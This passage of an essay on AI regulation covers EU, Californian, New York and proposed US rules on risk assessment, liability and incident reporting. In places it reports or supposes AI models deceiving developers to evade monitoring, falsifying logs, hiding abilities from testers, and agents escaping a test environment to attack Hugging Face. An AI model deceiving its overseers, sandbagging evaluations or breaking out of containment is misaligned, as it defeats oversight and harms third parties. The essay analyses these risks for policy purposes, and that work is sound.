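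The provider must also learn from the system after the sale, by collecting data on how it performs in use and adding any new risks to its analysis. The Act allows some learning before the sale too. In a regulatory sandbox, a provider tries out a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. If it follows the agreed plan in good faith, it isn't fined, but it must still pay for any damage. A provider can also test on the public outside a sandbox, normally with people's informed consent, and only if it can reverse or disregard the system's decisions, two protections that OpenAI's early ChatGPT users did not have.

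Little of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that postponed the rules for uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Member states have until August 2027 to open a sandbox. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives a lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

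In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU has only gained time. The delay also exposes a practical weakness of safety by design as a legal strategy. Regulators can't hold companies to a standard that nobody has written yet, and the experts writing it have less experience of AI failures than aviation authorities had of crashes.

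### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Sorting systems by use doesn't work for a model that people can use for almost anything, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under *Article 55*, providers of these models must assess and reduce risks that may arise from developing, selling or using the model. They must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission.

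These duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life and may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they find the risk acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. No official has to approve a model before release, so the AI Office mostly checks afterwards whether the company did what it promised.

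### Designing for security and paying for defects

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to installed software. Manufacturers must assess security risks during design, sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and limit the damage an intruder can do. This puts much of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 advice into law. Manufacturers must also supply security updates after release, normally for at least five years.

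Most of these requirements start on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours, and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Unlike most AI rules, this one applies even if nobody has suffered serious harm. It covers an AI app on a phone more clearly than a chatbot that people use only through a website.

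The new Product Liability Directive sets the rules for who pays when a product injures someone. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one once the person has shown that it is likely. A court can also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement, so a company that skips a required safeguard may lose a later lawsuit as a result.

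A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For software, that time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer still controls it, for example through updates. A developer therefore can't rely on what people knew at launch if it could have found and fixed the fault a year later.

It is less clear whether the man who ate bromide could have claimed under such a law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader hurt her foot, but the court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also says that information isn't a product. A chatbot developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are information too, but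 the injured user could reply that the chatbot is software and that dangerous advice is a defect in it.

Hugging Face couldn't use the directive at all, because only individuals can claim and the directive doesn't cover property used purely for business.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. It applies to developers of the most heavily trained models, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also follow that framework and publish a report on each new model by the time of release. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation,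 but it can't block a release on the basis of poor test results.

SB 53 explicitly covers internal deployment. As Pistillo notes, a large developer must assess and manage catastrophic risk from using its own models inside the company. It must also send the state regular summaries of those assessments.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after people lose control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to produce it. The developer has 15 days to report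 an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and now uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version would have counted only harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

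### One death under two sets of rules

Suppose that in 2028 a company sells a system for ranking incoming calls to an emergency call centre in Lyon. This is a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the system runs on a language model from a large Californian developer. A man reports smoke on his staircase, the system ranks his call near the bottom, and he dies before firefighters arrive. The table traces the reports under the AI Act, using the text published by the European Commission, including *Article 73*.

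| Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| The call centre | The company that sold the system, then the French authority | Immediately |
| The company that sold the system | The French authority | As soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days of learning of the death |
| The French authority | The European Commission | Immediately |
| The Californian developer, if it suspects that its model contributed | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay, and within 10 days under the Code of Practice |

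If the company that sold the system doesn't answer the call centre within 24 hours, the call centre takes over the company's duties, according to the law firm Freshfields. The French authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The company would have 15 days to report serious harm short of death, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the system were a medical device, the company would report the death under the rules for medical devices instead.

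After reporting, the company has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could hide the cause. Without that rule, a quick repair could destroy the evidence that other companies need to avoid the same mistake.

California probably wouldn't require the developer to report the man's death, even if he had died in Los Angeles. One death isn't a catastrophe under SB 53, and nobody lost control of the model, which ranked a call badly. But suppose the developer then discovers that the model has been falsifying its logs to get past the company's monitoring. If this materially increases catastrophic risk, California requires a report within 15 days, even if the deception hasn't hurt anyone. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, so the deception alone wouldn't meet it.

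If a neighbour had put out the fire, neither law would require anyone to report the bad ranking. The call centre would have had a warning as useful as the one United's pilots had before the TWA crash, but nobody would have to tell other call centres about it.

### What is wrong with incident reporting

Many reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and the law can't do much about incidents that nobody recognises, such as the bromide poisoning. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in a set of cloud services for generative AI. Those were faults in computer services, which engineers are used to monitoring, and monitors would probably miss a larger share of bad advice.

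Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most consequential failures may look like normal work. For example, an employee who has approved hundreds of good recommendations stops checking them and then approves a bad one. A person is still in charge on paper, but the organisation has lost its means of noticing the mistake. The article doesn't estimate how common this is, and an estimate would be hard to get from incident reports.

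Definitions of an incident also differ. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events that nearly caused harm, whereas the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) count only harm that happened. Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to count one fault that spreads through many products. If 1,000 call centres use the same faulty model, an authority might receive one report or 1,000, and the total would depend more on the counting rule than on the danger. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a 2024 paper, predicted that authorities would struggle to judge consistently whether an incident is serious enough to report.

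Researchers know even less about whether companies' responses work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three databases and used language models to classify the responses in 6,893 of them. They had to add categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk to cover restrictions and corrections, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. At least one of these new categories appeared in 77 to 81 percent of the classified entries, depending on the database. The study can't show whether any response prevented a repeat, or even whether a company did what it had announced. News articles rarely contain the logs, training changes and staff decisions that an investigator would need.

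Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI. Reports under Article 73 go to national authorities and then to the Commission, with no duty to share the lessons with competitors. California plans to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, but these will cover only a few severe incidents and won't replace thousands of reports like those NASA receives from pilots. Unlike those pilots, an AI company that volunteers a near miss may give evidence to regulators, journalists and people who want to sue it. A body that can't impose fines would be a better place to send such reports, provided it passes on warnings quickly.

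### Where a check can stand

Most of these laws concentrate their checks around the time a product goes on sale. That suits a toaster, which can't hurt the public before it leaves the factory. For AI, a regulator could also intervene earlier.

| When the check happens | Evidence available | Harm it comes too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The planned size, data and safeguards | None from this model |
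| Before internal deployment | Tests of the trained model | Harm during training and testing |
| Before public release | Tests, and experience inside the company | Harm from the company's own use |

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues for the earliest check because a model may hide its abilities from testers, and someone may steal or leak a dangerous model that its developer had decided never to release. The think tank wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require guarantees before development starts. But regulators know least about what a model will do before it is trained. The amount of computing is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so an early check based on it would stop some harmless models and let some dangerous ones through.

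The break-ins of 2026 are strong evidence that a check at release comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still measuring what they could do. Even a check before internal deployment wouldn't have prevented this, because the regulator would have relied on tests like the one the agents escaped from. The law would have to regulate the testing itself, for example by requiring isolation, monitoring and a person who must stop the test when an alarm goes off. Regulators already do this for other dangerous experiments, such as by requiring a laboratory to have the right containment before it studies how deadly a virus is.

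### The argument over the research exemption

The AI Act may not cover such tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Another clause exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing, so lawyers have argued that the Act does not cover the break-ins.

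Pistillo of Apollo Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, examined the wider question in 2025, before the break-ins. He concluded that the Act probably covers a good deal of internal deployment. A company can put a system into service for its own use in the EU, and a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) treats a general-purpose model as on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and the recital exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights.

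Pistillo thinks the exemption for science is narrow, because the Act contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products. He draws on the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions that limit people's exposure. By this analogy, a university experiment with one isolated agent would be science. A company's test with tens of thousands of agents, some of which reached the internet, would be hard to describe as small or controlled. But the analogy doesn't bind courts, and it doesn't affect the separate exemption for testing before release.

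That exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which remains subject to the Act, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection. OpenAI's test reached the real world by accident, and the lawmakers were probably thinking of deliberate testing. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to deal with risks from *developing* a model as well as from selling it. The article would be easiest to apply if a model in the tests was already on sale in the EU, and hardest for one that no customer had ever used.

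The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026 to demand information from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI had by then notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission has asked developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of.

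On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission proves a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

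AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that EU officials insist the law is strong enough. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that critics complain about the pace and staffing of enforcement. A court might eventually settle what the research exemption covers, but lawmakers could do it sooner. They could exempt research only while it stays isolated, which would spare most university researchers and put the burden on companies whose tests can reach other people's computers.

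### The American proposals of autumn 2026

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three bills before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The bills differ in what they require of developers before anyone finds a problem. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it leaves developers the most freedom to learn as they go. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug makers must from the FDA. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, but the check would come at release, which was too late for Hugging Face.

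The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI developers and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, much like the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo modelled. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the protection that Hugging Face lacks under the EU's directive. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. By then, at the rate Barak cites, AI could complete tasks eight times as long.

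Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait would add a check at internal deployment, where a mistake could carry over into every later model. If a flawed model writes the training code and grades the tests for its successor, the developer may end up with two flawed models and no reliable way to examine either.

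David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. In 1979, Wildavsky made the related prediction that heavy regulation would drive out small firms. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up can't. SB 53 partly addresses this by putting most of the duties on companies with large revenues. That protects small firms from the cost, but it doesn't stop large ones from influencing how the regulator writes its tests. To prevent that, the regulator needs experts who don't depend on the companies for information or for their next job.

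The other main objection is delay, since patients would wait longer for a drug that AI might help to discover, and foreign rivals wouldn't have to wait. If a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days that held up all its work would lengthen the interval to eight or nine months. The real delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with the older model. A law would bind American rivals equally, so none would fall behind the others by being careful, but a lead of only two or three months over a foreign company might disappear.

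It is less certain how much anyone would learn in that time. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first signs of trouble in May to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a 60-day wait would only just have been long enough. If a model causes a serious failure once every 100 days on average, a 60-day wait has about a 45 percent chance of including one, and a 90-day wait about 59 percent, and somebody still has to notice the failure. A wait that ended automatically would therefore let many faults through. The wait would be a much stronger check if, before using the model to develop its successor, the developer had to show the evaluators which faults it had looked for and how likely it was to have found them.
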